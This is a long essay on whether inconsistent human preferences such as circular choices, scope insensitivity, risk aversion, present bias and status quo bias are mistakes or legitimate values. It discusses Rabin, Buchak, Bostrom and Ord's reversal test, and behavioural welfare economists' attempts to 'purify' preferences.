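The philosopher James Dreier proposed a test in 1996 that avoids judging whether Maurice's feelings are reasonable. Maurice now claims to prefer home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to the mountains. If so, transitivity requires him to prefer home without cowardice to the mountains. He can never face this choice, because refusing the mountains makes staying at home cowardly, but he can imagine it. If he would stay at home once nobody could call it cowardly, his preferences are transitive. If he would still go to the mountains, cowardice doesn't explain his preferences, and they are still circular.

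Filipović objects that Herb could pass this test too. He only has to say that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" is better than Volkswagen, and his circular preferences come out as rational. This is a good objection if consistency is all that rationality requires. But Herb says he only wants a higher return, and hating to see Fiat next to Volkswagen doesn't change the return on either. He is making a mistake by the standard of his own goal, and we can say so without a list of permitted feelings. If he gave up that goal and admitted that he buys shares to indulge his feelings about cars, his preferences would be odd but no longer obviously wrong.

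In 2020 Mamou argued that this is not a problem for decision theory, because the theory starts from a description that already includes every detail relevant to the person. She therefore can't escape an inconsistency by inventing distinctions later. Filipović answers that anyone with circular preferences usually has some reason for them, which she would have included from the start. He would rather require transitivity for only some kinds of choice. We could then require it of Herb when he buys shares but not of Maurice when he plans a holiday. This keeps the axiom strict where it applies, but deciding where it applies again requires judging which preferences are reasonable.

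### Preferences about the world and about oneself

Stuart Armstrong, whose theorem with Mindermann came up earlier, has tried to combine people's preferences into a utility function that isn't limited to states of the world. He distinguishes preferences about the world from preferences about personal identity, meaning the sort of person one wants to be.

He values both reducing poverty and reducing the risk of human extinction. If the best use of his efforts turned out to be working on only one of them, he wouldn't mind. He also values being generous and reading interesting books, but he would certainly complain if he ended up never reading again, or never being generous again. For the first pair he is content to add up the utilities. For the second he prefers something like a smooth minimum, which depends mostly on whichever value is doing worse. If G and R measure how well he does at generosity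 and reading, and both matter equally, the formula is

(e^(−G) × G + e^(−R) × R) ÷ (e^(−G) + e^(−R)).

| Generosity | Reading | Sum | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | about 0.07 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The sum is the same for both lives, but the smooth minimum strongly favours the balanced one. Either can serve as a utility function, so wanting balance is coherent. But Armstrong wants, over long periods, both to be generous and to read, so he values a feature of a history. The same could be true of the father who wants to teach his daughter himself and the woman who wants to be someone who keeps promises.

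Armstrong counts something as a basic preference only if it appears in the person's own thinking, for instance as a judgement that one outcome was better than another or that some action was foolish. This rules out a preference for whichever history contains exactly what the person did, because nobody thinks that history is the best possible one. He admits that some of his choices about how to combine preferences are arbitrary, and he would let people's views about their own preferences change the method.

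### A reading that can still find mistakes

Freeman's criterion of fit also gives us a reason to reject the proof's trivial function, which assigns 1 to whatever she did. That function is as long as the record of what she did, so it doesn't compress the record or predict anything. A single extra number for regret, however, might account for many of someone's choices between gambles. Fit doesn't tell us whether to count that regret as something that person values or as a bias.

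The proposal works best if outcomes include features of history, but only those that the person says she cares about before we examine her choices. If the doctor says beforehand that she cares about fairness, her coin toss is not a mistake. The professor would probably say that the dean's other offers don't make a contract better or worse. If so, she can't make her circular preferences consistent by counting contract A as two different outcomes, and at least one of her three preferences is a bias by the standard of coherence.

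A woman with Allais's preferences is harder to judge. If she told us beforehand that she would hate to lose a guaranteed fortune by gambling, both choices can reflect valid preferences. If she said she cares only about the money, at least one of the choices is a mistake. But most people haven't thought about this until someone shows them the gambles. If she first mentions regret after learning that her choices conflict, she may have noticed something that mattered to her all along, or she may be looking for an excuse.

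## Hard cases: numbers, risk, time and the status quo

People tend to offer about as much money to save a few birds as to save many. They also turn down bets that favour them, take money today over more money tomorrow, and prefer to leave things as they are. Psychologists usually count these habits as biases, but each has defenders who think it expresses something people value.

### Saving 2,000 birds or 200,000

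In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues told more than 800 shoppers at two American malls about migrating waterfowl that were dying in ponds of waste oil. They asked how much each household would pay per year, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with nets. They told one group that the nets would save about 2,000 birds a year, another about 20,000 and a third about 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. In a related survey, people offered an average of $144 to limit the damage from small oil spills, but only $95 to limit the damage from spills of all sizes.

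*Beyond ordinal scales*, a paper on animal welfare in policy analysis, gives the bird study as the classic example of scope insensitivity. The study used contingent valuation, a survey method that is the only way to put a price on damage to wildlife that people care about but never use. Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, recounts how Exxon hired consultants to discredit the method after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989. The bird study came out of the research that Exxon sponsored.

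Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, defended contingent valuation. He blamed insensitivity to scope on poor questionnaires and pointed to more than thirty tests on separate groups of people. He also reread a much-cited graph that supposedly showed Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. He concluded from the graph that they would pay 50 per cent more.

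Later evidence is less favourable to Carson. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, reviewed 111 studies for a book that BP funded. They judged that 54 per cent of the studies failed to show that people would pay more for a larger amount of the environmental good. The failure rate rose from 49 per cent up to 2001 to 59 per cent afterwards, although one would expect questionnaires to have improved.

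Even when people offer more for a larger benefit, they often offer only a little more. Scope elasticity is roughly the percentage by which offers rise when the benefit grows by 1 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.2, people offer about 58 per cent more to save ten times as many birds. Burrows and colleagues could calculate elasticities for 21 studies, of which 12 were below 0.2 and only three above 0.5. Whitehead, who worked for the State of Florida on its case against BP, replies that no objective threshold exists for an adequate elasticity. He is right that economic theory requires people to value more of a good thing more highly but doesn't specify how much more.

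Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, found elasticities of 0.588 and 0.576 after showing people the Amazon rainforest in virtual reality or on video. Participants would pay roughly 70 per cent more to protect half of the forest than to protect a fifth. But unlike the shoppers, who saw only one number, everyone in this study put a value on both programmes, and someone who sees both numbers can easily adjust one answer to fit the other.

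### An error about quantity or a wish to contribute?

One explanation is that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and offer an amount based on how much the picture upsets them. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. If that is what happened, the shoppers left out the number of birds, which they would have considered important, so their answers were mistakes by the standard of their own goals.

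Some shoppers may instead have cared about the survival of the species. According to the questionnaire, 8.5 million waterfowl used the flyway, so 200,000 deaths a year were only about 2 per cent of the total. Someone who wants there to be plenty of ducks has little reason to pay more to prevent a loss of 2 per cent than a loss of much less than 1 per cent.

Others may have wanted to do their part. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch criticized such surveys, suggesting that people who answer them are buying moral satisfaction, often called a warm glow. Carson answered that economists don't care why people want something, as long as they would actually pay for it.

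Experiments on donations give this explanation some support. *Unit Asking* reports that people give much more to a group of needy people if they first say how much they would give to one of them. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) describes four studies with 2,045 people in which this question raised donations by a one-off amount, and larger groups did not get more. This is what we would expect if people were paying to take part. However, a fifth study, which used contingent valuation, found that the size of the group mattered, and when the blog Data Colada repeated the original experiment, people gave more for twenty children than for one.

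We could help separate the explanations by asking a shopper whether she would rather have her $80 save 2,000 birds or 200,000. If she only wants to have contributed, she won't mind which. Nearly everyone would presumably choose 200,000, which would show that they care about the number, though not how much they care.

None of the shoppers contradicted themselves, since each answered only one version. A utility function that rises steeply for the first 2,000 birds and then hardly at all would fit an offer of $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000. But suppose the 200,000 birds are dying at a hundred ponds, 2,000 at each, and a shopper would pay $80 each time someone asked her to cover one more pond. She would then pay $8,000 to save the birds one pond at a time and $88 to save them all at once. No utility function over money and birds fits both answers, so on Freeman's proposal at least one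 of them is a bias. She could correct it by offering more for 200,000 birds or less for 2,000.

She could also say that she values each act of giving. Her answers would then be consistent, but only if her utility function covers how the birds were saved as well as how many survive. We can test whether she does value giving this way, for instance by asking if she would want her money back on learning that the nets didn't work. We can't determine how much a duck's life is worth from her other answers.

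### Caution and the value of money

In expected utility theory, the standard explanation for risk aversion is that each extra dollar is worth less to people than the one before. A commenter on *Terminal Bias*, a 2012 LessWrong post, gave the example of choosing a certain $1 billion over a 90 per cent chance of $2 billion. The second billion would improve his life far less than the first, so the choice would maximise his expected utility. For the same reason, someone whose total wealth is $100,000 is right to insure her house.

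The post was about people who avoid risk more than the declining value of each extra dollar can explain. It called this a bias, because a rational agent should judge how good each outcome is separately from how likely it is. It also noted that considering only the worst outcome takes much less computation and works well in chess, where an opponent is trying to bring that outcome about. If human intelligence evolved to outwit rivals, it isn't surprising that people are cautious even when nobody is working against them.

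He found this persuasive because it explained where the habit came from and offered a better replacement. But he realised one could say the same about love and friendship, which he was not willing to give up. So he put values and biases on a continuum. Love uses up time and energy, as all values do, whereas risk aversion damages a person's ability to pursue everything else she wants.

One commenter, who had made career sacrifices for love and didn't regret them, pointed out that a difference of degree isn't much use unless we can calculate it. It is also unclear how much damage caution does. Someone who always buys the warranty loses some money but may think the peace of mind is worth it.

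### Rabin's theorem

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that the declining value of each extra dollar can't explain much caution about small sums. In his best-known example, someone who for that reason would turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110, however rich or poor she was, must also turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum at all.

The same reasoning applies to the washing machine warranty, which costs $60 and covers a 5 per cent risk of losing $400. Suppose the buyer knows the odds and would buy it at any level of wealth, purely because each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last. Let the value of a dollar at her present wealth be 1 unit.

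1. Paying $60 costs her at least 60 units. In return she avoids a 1 in 20 chance of losing $400, so that loss must be at least 20 × 60 = 1,200 units.
2. This is an average of 3 units for each dollar lost. Since dollars become more valuable as she gets poorer, a dollar must be worth at least 3 units by the time she has lost $400.
3. She would make the same choice if she were richer, so the same ratio applies there. A dollar is worth at most 1/3 of a unit once she is $400 richer, at most 1/9 once she is $800 richer, and so on.
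4. The first $400 she wins is therefore worth at most 400 units, the next $400 at most 133, and the next at most 44. However much she wins, the total never exceeds 600.

For her, losing $400 is at least twice as bad as winning a billion dollars is good, so she would have to turn down a coin toss between the two, which hardly anyone would do.

A single warranty purchase fits some utility function, but this shows how strange that function must be if she would always buy one. If she would also accept the coin toss, no utility function over money fits both choices, and by the proposal's standard at least one is a bias. This time her other choices suggest it is the warranty, because a utility function that fits it would have her turn down almost every good opportunity that involved a chance of losing $400. This conclusion doesn't follow if she is also buying peace of mind, but then the declining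 value of money doesn't explain her choice.

### Buchak's defence of caution

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* that caution can be rational in its own right. On her theory, people may differ in how much weight they give to the worst that could happen, just as they differ in what they like. To value a gamble, we list its outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The gamble's risk-weighted expected utility is

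u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The calculation starts from the worst outcome, because she is sure to do at least that well. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on her chance of getting at least that improvement. The function r turns chances into weights, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. For a cautious person, r(p) is smaller than p, so a chance of something better counts for less.

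Suppose every dollar is worth the same to the warranty buyer, but she is very cautious, with r(p) = p⁴. Without the warranty, the worst outcome is losing $400, and she has a 95 per cent chance of doing $400 better than that. The gamble is worth −400 + 0.95⁴ × 400, or about −$74, so she will gladly pay $60 to avoid it. But she will accept a coin toss between losing $400 and winning any sum above $6,000, because at $6,000 the toss is worth −400 + 0.5⁴ × 6,400 = 0. Buchak's theory can explain her caution without implying that she would turn down such a toss for a billion dollars. With the milder r(p) = p², it also allows both of the popular choices in the Allais paradox.

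This kind of caution violates the independence axiom, so Gustafsson's dealer could set traps for her. Its results also depend on how many risks she considers together. If she buys a hundred such warranties over her life, for appliances that break down independently, she pays $6,000 to avoid an average loss of $2,000. Without them, her chance of losing more than $6,000 is less than 1 in 10,000. If we apply her r(p) = p⁴ to the total, going without all hundred is only as bad as a certain loss of about $2,920.

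So if she cares about how much money she ends up with, buying the warranties one at a time is a mistake even by her own cautious standard. She could learn this from arithmetic, and it might well change her mind.

The calculation doesn't help with a risk she will face only once, such as an operation that will probably cure her back pain but could leave her unable to walk. She may know all the probabilities, have no false beliefs about either outcome, and still want to give the worst case extra weight. Under Freeman's proposal this is a bias, because she isn't maximising expected utility. Buchak would call it one of several reasonable attitudes. They disagree about how much a bad possibility should count, and more facts about the operation would not settle that. Buchak seems to have the better case here, because the usual argument that averages work out in the long run doesn't apply to a risk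 she takes only once.

### A hundred today or 120 tomorrow

Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In a simple model, a person values an immediate payoff in full and multiplies every future payoff by the same fraction, such as 0.7.

| Offer | Value of $100 | Value of $120 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 today or $120 tomorrow | 100 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | $100 |
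| $100 in 30 days or $120 in 31 days | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | $120 |

When the wait is a month away, she is happy to wait an extra day to get $120 instead of $100. But when day 30 comes and she can have the $100 immediately, she wants to switch.

In 2021 Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer combined 220 estimates of present bias from 28 articles using the same experimental method. They found that people were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely. They also found signs that researchers had been somewhat more likely to report results that showed the bias. The 0.7 in the table represents a much stronger present bias than the typical estimate for money.

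A preference for money today can be sensible. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a promised payment will never arrive, however long the wait. Then $120 tomorrow is worth an average of $84, and she is right to take the $100 today. In the later pair, both payments are equally doubtful, so she is right to choose the larger one. She is also right to switch on day 30, when the $100 is no longer just a promise. The numbers are the same as in the table, but she hasn't made a mistake unless she is wrong about the risk.

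Now suppose she trusts the payer completely and a friend would lend her $100 until tomorrow without interest. She could borrow and spend $100 today, wait for the larger payment, and have $20 left after repaying her friend. Taking the $100 would then be a mistake for almost any goal she might have. Facts about trust and borrowing can therefore settle many disputes about money, but they are less helpful for cake or sleep, which she can't borrow.

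### Does the earlier or the later self err?

If she has no such reasons, one could say that she is wrong on day 30, since she preferred to wait on each of the thirty days before. One could also say that her earlier selves had no right to decide for her, because they weren't the ones who had to wait.

Sometimes the later self knows more. A woman may plan to give birth without painkillers and then ask for them during labour. She now knows how much it hurts, which she could only guess at before, so it would be cruel to hold her to the plan just because she made it calmly. In the money example, the person choosing has learned nothing new by day 30, and only the date has changed.

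Freeman's proposal doesn't favour either self. In the discussion of *What is Metaethics?*, someone suggested that the utility function might replace short-term preferences with long-term ones. Freeman answered that caring about the long term might help a person survive but was no "more or less valid" than caring about the short term. He also allowed preferences to differ over time, so we could give the woman one utility function for today and another for day 30. Each choice would then reflect a valid preference when she made it, and the reversal would not be a bias.

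If we insist on a single function for the whole month, we have to treat at least one of her choices as an error. Her other behavior gives us good reason to pick the impatient choice. To be consistently impatient, she would have to take the $100 in both cases, which she would do if, for example, she multiplied the value of a payment by 0.8 for each day of delay. A payment of $100 in 30 days would then be worth about 12 cents to her today, and someone who plans holidays or pays rent doesn't value the future that little.

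This argument works only against extreme impatience. A man of 25 might care slightly less about each year of his life than about the one before it, spend his money accordingly, and accept at 70 that he has little left. His choices are consistent and he has foreseen the result. Anyone who still thinks he should have saved more believes he owed something to his older self, which is a moral view he may not share.

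### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In a survey they cite, researchers asked two groups of California electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred their existing service, and only 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred their existing service, and only 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

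Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four scenarios from the 1988 article that first demonstrated the effect in experiments. Across two samples of just over 300 Americans each, they found clear support for it in three. In one of these, people divided a budget between safer cars and safer roads, and the odds of choosing a given division were at least 2.4 times as high when it was the current one as when another was. In the fourth, people showed little attachment to the colour of a car they had ordered. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because changing the colour is free and has a predictable result, whereas in the other scenarios people may have imagined costs or risks that the description didn't mention. If so, some apparent status quo bias is reasonable caution.

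Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to tell when a preference for the status quo is a mistake. Their main example is a safe method of increasing human intelligence, which many people expect to have bad consequences overall. The test goes as follows:

1. Someone judges that increasing intelligence would make things worse.
2. We ask whether reducing it would make things better. She will almost certainly say no.
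3. She is now committed to thinking that the present level is better than slightly higher and slightly lower ones.
4. We ask why. Intelligence could have had many different average levels, and few of them can be better than the levels on both sides. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours happened to be one.
5. If she has no good explanation, we should suspect that she prefers the present level because it is the present one.

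The LessWrong entry *reversal test* applies the same test to lifespan. Someone who thinks longer lives would be bad should either accept that shorter lives would be better or give strong reasons why the present length happens to be best.

There is sometimes a good explanation. Raising or lowering someone's body temperature by five degrees would be harmful, because evolution has adjusted the rest of the body to the usual temperature. The change itself may also have drawbacks, even if the new level would have been just as good from the start. Bostrom and Ord accept that explanations like these can pass the test.

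They devised a second version to deal with the drawbacks of making a change. In it, a chemical gets into the water supply and will lower everyone's intelligence, but doctors can offset this exactly with a permanent treatment. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the chemical disappears, so people who have had the treatment will become more intelligent than anyone was before. Someone who would not want the doctors to reverse the treatment and bring intelligence back down apparently thinks that the higher level is better after all. If she accepted the drawbacks of the treatment to prevent a loss, she needs to explain why the same drawbacks would be too great for a gain of the same size.

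Clarke (2016) argues that the test needs modifying, is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and can be passed in a way they overlook. Even in its original form, the test applies only to claims about what would have good consequences. Bostrom and Ord set aside cases in which people simply like what they have. They concede that students who refuse to exchange a mug they have just received may have become attached to it, and that this need not be irrational.

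### Attachment to what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this kind of attachment in *Rescuing Conservatism*. He argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with something somewhat better. If a developer offers to replace an old library with a finer building, someone who values that particular library, and not just architectural merit, can agree that the new building would be better and still refuse.

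A ranking of future world-states has trouble representing her view. If the finer library had been built first, she would have refused to replace it with the one she now defends. So her preference between the two libraries reverses depending on which is already there. If utility depends only on future world-states, at least one of these preferences is a bias, but both may follow from a single wish to look after what earlier generations have left if utility can also depend on history.

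Cohen's argument is plausible for libraries and more so for friends, but it doesn't justify every preference for the status quo, because nobody values a particular number of power cuts for its own sake. The electricity customers may have had other reasons to prefer the service they had, since those with reliable service may have bought freezers and those without it generators. Researchers could test this by swapping the two groups' service for a year, paying for any new equipment, and asking again. If most people then preferred their new service, they had probably overestimated how much they would mind the change.

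Opposition to raising human intelligence is harder to classify. Someone who fears that cleverer people would build deadlier weapons is making a prediction that evidence could show to be wrong. Someone else might see humanity as it is now the way Cohen saw valuable old things, and not want it improved even if every prediction were favourable. The reversal test can't refute him, because he doesn't claim that our present intelligence has the best consequences. We can still ask how much he would let other people give up for his attachment, such as a cure for dementia that greater intelligence would lead to. Cohen himself thought a large enough improvement could outweigh the reason to keep what exists.

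## Purified preferences in welfare economics

Economists usually judge a policy by whether it gives people more of what they prefer. This works only if people's choices reveal one consistent ranking, and the experiments with mugs, snacks and gambles suggest that they often don't. Many behavioural economists responded by treating the inconsistencies as errors of reasoning. They try to work out which preferences a person would supposedly have acted on without those errors, and measure her welfare by how far those preferences are satisfied. In a 2012 book, Hausman called this purifying preferences.

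Freeman's proposal has much the same structure, since he also wanted to remove false beliefs and bad planning and respect whatever was left. But economists have worked out their methods in much more detail and have argued for longer about whether anything coherent is left.

### Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein begin their case with a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter. The director knows which foods are healthier, and she has to put something at the front. She can't give customers what they would have chosen on their own, because their choices depend on where she puts the food. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should try to make customers better off, "as judged by themselves".

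The customers' choices don't reveal that judgement, so the director needs another way to find it. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Suppose a customer called Joe eats whichever is in front, cake or fruit. With full attention, he would notice the fruit at the back. With complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, he would know how a daily slice of cake would affect him over ten years, and with complete self-control, he would act on his decision. The director should put in front whatever this improved Joe would take.

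Infante and colleagues compare this with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent overrules a real desire for something pleasant, and nobody would say the child was mistaken about wanting it. If Joe's choice of cake is a mistake, however, the director can steer him away from it and still say she is respecting his judgement. Her claim depends on the improved Joe having a definite preference that doesn't change with the display. Thaler and Sunstein assume he has such a preference but do not argue for it.

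### Correcting a patient's answers

Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a more exact method in 2001. They imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered survey questions about gambles between different states of health, but no utility function fits all the answers. Ideally, an interviewer would have pointed out the conflicts and let the patient reconsider. Since it is too late for that, the doctor corrects the answers herself:

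1. She fits them to cumulative prospect theory, a model by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. It resembles expected utility theory, except that people give probabilities uneven weights and count losses more heavily than equal gains.
2. The fitted model gives her the patient's utilities, probability weights and degree of loss aversion.
3. She keeps the utilities, puts the true probabilities back in place of the weights, and counts losses the same as gains.
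4. She chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility.

We can try this on the traveller whose answers about Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam did not fit any single utility function. Suppose her other answers show that she gives a weight of 0.42 to a 50 per cent chance, 0.57 to a 75 per cent chance and 0.71 to a 90 per cent chance. These weights are close to Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates for typical people. Bangkok, which she found as good as a 75 per cent chance of Cardiff, then has a utility of 0.57 instead of 0.75.

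| Lottery | Value with her weights | Value after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of Cardiff or Bangkok | 0.57 + 0.42 × 0.43 = 0.75 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.785 |
| 90% Cardiff, 10% Amsterdam | 0.71 | 0.9 |

The model fits both of the traveller's answers only if it includes the weights. Without them, it recommends the second lottery, which she turned down. The calculation in the middle column is the same as Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. Buchak would treat the weights as a reasonable attitude to risk, whereas the correction treats them as a distortion, and we can't tell from the traveller's answers which view is right.

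Infante and colleagues object that nobody has found the error that the method is meant to correct. The experimenter tells people who face Allais's gambles all the probabilities, and someone who has read that an outcome has a 1 per cent chance will say "1 per cent" if you ask her. She has no false belief about the probability, even though she chooses as if she did. The correction for losses has a similar weakness. It would lower the mug owners' price towards the choosers' price, but the two prices don't show that people weigh gains correctly and losses incorrectly.

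Bleichrodt and his colleagues admit that it is controversial whether true underlying preferences exist. They defend their assumptions as the best available when someone has to decide quickly from rough data. Their critics call this use of the method regularisation and don't object to it. An economist whose model gives every job seeker one home has to pick an address for people who have two homes or none, but she doesn't claim to have discovered where they really live. Likewise, a doctor who wants her own decisions to follow expected utility theory may simplify a patient's answers to fit it, without claiming that the patient was wrong.

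### Rankings that a person never reverses

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) assess welfare from people's choices without guessing at what lies behind them. They separate the objects a person chooses between from ancillary conditions, such as the order of the options, the default and the time at which she chooses. These conditions may affect her choice, but a planner considers them irrelevant to her welfare. One option is better for her than another if she never chooses the other when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If she sometimes chooses each when both are available, the planner leaves them unranked.

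This ranking can never go in a circle. Suppose it put A above B, B above C and C above A. Offered all three, the person would have to choose one while a higher-ranked one was available, which the definition rules out. So the method gives the professor with the three contracts a usable ranking, without anyone having to decide which of her three preferences was the mistake. In pairs, she chose A over B, B over C and C over A. If she would take A when the dean offers all three, then A is better for her than B, and B is better than C. A and C are unranked, because she chose C when offered only those two but would choose A from all three.

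The drawback is that the method may rank very few options. Suppose the cafeteria also serves boiled cabbage, which Joe never takes. The method ranks both cake and fruit as better for him than cabbage, but it can't rank cake against fruit, which is the only comparison the director asked about. A single exception is enough to prevent a ranking, so cake and fruit would still be unranked if Joe had taken fruit every day for ten years and cake once.

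Under Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, even a million dollars next month may not count as better than $100 today. Take the present-biased person described earlier, who values every future payment at 0.7 of its amount, and suppose that she can predict her own behaviour. Offered only these two payments, she would wait for the million. But suppose that on each day in between she could stop waiting and take slightly more than 70 per cent of what she could get the day after. On day 29 she would take about $700,000 rather than wait one more day. On day 28 she would take about $490,000 rather than wait for the $700,000, and so on back to day 1, when she would take about $32. She foresees that waiting will get her only $32, so she takes the $100 today. She has chosen $100 when a million was available, so neither payment ranks above the other. Bernheim and Rangel prove a general result that covers cases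 like this one, and they accept that their ranking may be of little use for long-term plans such as saving for retirement.

A planner can get more rankings by excluding some choices from the evidence. Bernheim later suggested excluding a choice if the person's understanding of her options conflicts with the information she has, and if she would otherwise have chosen differently. That rule would exclude the traveller's walk north if she had passed a sign pointing south to the station. It wouldn't exclude the choice of $100, since that person understood her options. Anyone who wants to exclude that choice needs to argue that choices made under strong temptation are a poor guide to what is good for people. This is plausible, but the choices themselves don't show it.

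The planner also has to decide what counts as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that a feature counts if it would change with somebody else making the choice. A red car is red whoever picks it, but it is no longer "chosen by the consumer at the last minute" if the planner picks it. Sen's dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket out of politeness. By this rule, the rudeness of taking it is an ancillary condition, because eating it wouldn't be rude if her host had put it on her plate. She takes an apple only when there are two, so "apple" and "nothing" are unranked for her. That seems too cautious, because she would probably have enjoyed the apple.

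### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification relies on a strange picture of people, in which a rational agent with consistent preferences sits inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Research on attention, memory and temptation describes the shell, but nobody explains how the agent arrives at its preferences, and their consistency is assumed. Kahneman had similarly argued in 1996 that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones.

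To show that consistency can't be taken for granted, they imagine sending SuperReasoner to the cafeteria. He has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every piece of published information, but the same tastes and feelings as Joe. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. He may still be unable to say which is better overall, because no known formula converts enjoyment into health. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he lets that feeling decide. In that case, removing all of Joe's errors would not change his choices.

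A perfectly rational person might settle on a ranking and stick to it to avoid being turned into a money pump, but she doesn't need a ranking for that. Someone who refuses every exchange, whatever she starts with, can't be exploited, though no ranking of the options explains all her refusals. And if SuperReasoner did pick a ranking arbitrarily, the director would learn nothing from it about Joe, who hasn't picked one.

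Another possible reply is that psychologists have already found the rational agent. Many of them distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and we could identify the agent with the slow kind. Infante and colleagues answer that deliberate thinking evolved later and seems mainly to help the automatic processes when they get stuck, so there is no particular reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

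The argument is persuasive about Joe, partly because he is nearly indifferent and would pay only a small premium for whichever food is in front. It is less persuasive when a display leads someone to buy a product that is identical to a cheaper one on the next shelf, since SuperReasoner would surely save the money. The argument shows that finding an outside influence on a choice is not enough to establish an error. Someone also has to show that the person's other values determine which option is better.

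### Regret in front of the mirror

Hausman replied that purification requires no inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. We can then say that health matters more to him than the pleasure of sweets, and that he would choose fruit if he were thinking clearly. This conclusion relies only on ordinary facts about Joe. Hausman also thinks preferences are evidence of what is good for a person, and better evidence when she is well informed and free of distortions. He doesn't think welfare consists in satisfying preferences, even purified ones, so he has less at stake than Thaler and Sunstein.

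Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, respond by describing a more complicated Joe. He cares about health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that a person can be too much of a slave to his resolutions. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. When he is hungry and facing the cake in the cafeteria, he thinks that today is a day for spontaneity, and he would regret not having brought enough money to buy it. If we asked him which mood represents his true self, his answer would probably depend on his mood at the time.

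Hausman also suggested running experiments that present people with their options in an unbiased way. His critics reply that psychologists have been looking for such a way for decades. For example, people often choose a bet that will probably win a little over a long shot that could win a lot, but put a higher price on the long shot, even though choosing and pricing both seem like fair ways to ask someone what she prefers.

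The two sides describe different kinds of people, and both kinds exist. If Joe also regrets the cake while he is eating it, and asks the director to move it out of sight, then his hungry self and his calm self agree about which of them to trust. We could then reasonably call the cake a mistake without imagining a rational agent inside him. But if he defends eating the cake when he is hungry and regrets it only in front of the mirror, his regret is only half of the evidence.

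*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* proposes prioritizing choices that fit a plan based on a commitment the person stably holds and cares about. This could justify favoring fruit if Joe has such a plan. However, the proposal is not meant to cover every choice, and the more complicated Joe may be just as committed to spontaneity.

### Coherence without an inner agent

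Preferences can also be purified without any claim about how people's minds produce them. For Broome, rationality depends on how a person's attitudes fit together, however she came to have them. A friend who points out a contradiction can make you more rational in this sense without improving your ability to reason. We could therefore define someone's purified preferences as those of an imaginary version of her who meets all the requirements of rationality but otherwise differs from her as little as possible.

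Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and intends to choose cake. These attitudes are inconsistent, but they become consistent if we replace the intention to choose cake with an intention to choose fruit, so Joe has a purified preference for fruit. This gives Hausman's verdict a clear meaning and avoids the objection that nobody has found an inner rational agent.

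But dropping Joe's intention to stay healthy would also remove the clash with only one change. The defender can break the tie by replying that health is generally good for people. That is sensible if, like Hausman, we treat preferences as only one kind of evidence about welfare. However, we are then relying on a view about what is good for people, and no longer on Joe's attitudes alone. Such a tie-breaker also won't always be available. Reversing any one of the professor's three preferences makes her consistent, and we can't settle whether a better title is worth $500 to her by appealing to a general truth about welfare.

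### Thoma's defence of unranked options

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, asks whether purified preferences are supposed to exist already. If they do, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own actual preference, which is weakness of will. This is hard to believe of people who choose Allais's pattern, since they don't seem to be giving in to anything. If purified preferences are only what a person would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what she wants now. For example, Thoma might have no desire to read or learn if she already had all publicly available information, but that doesn't mean she has no interest in reading and learning now.

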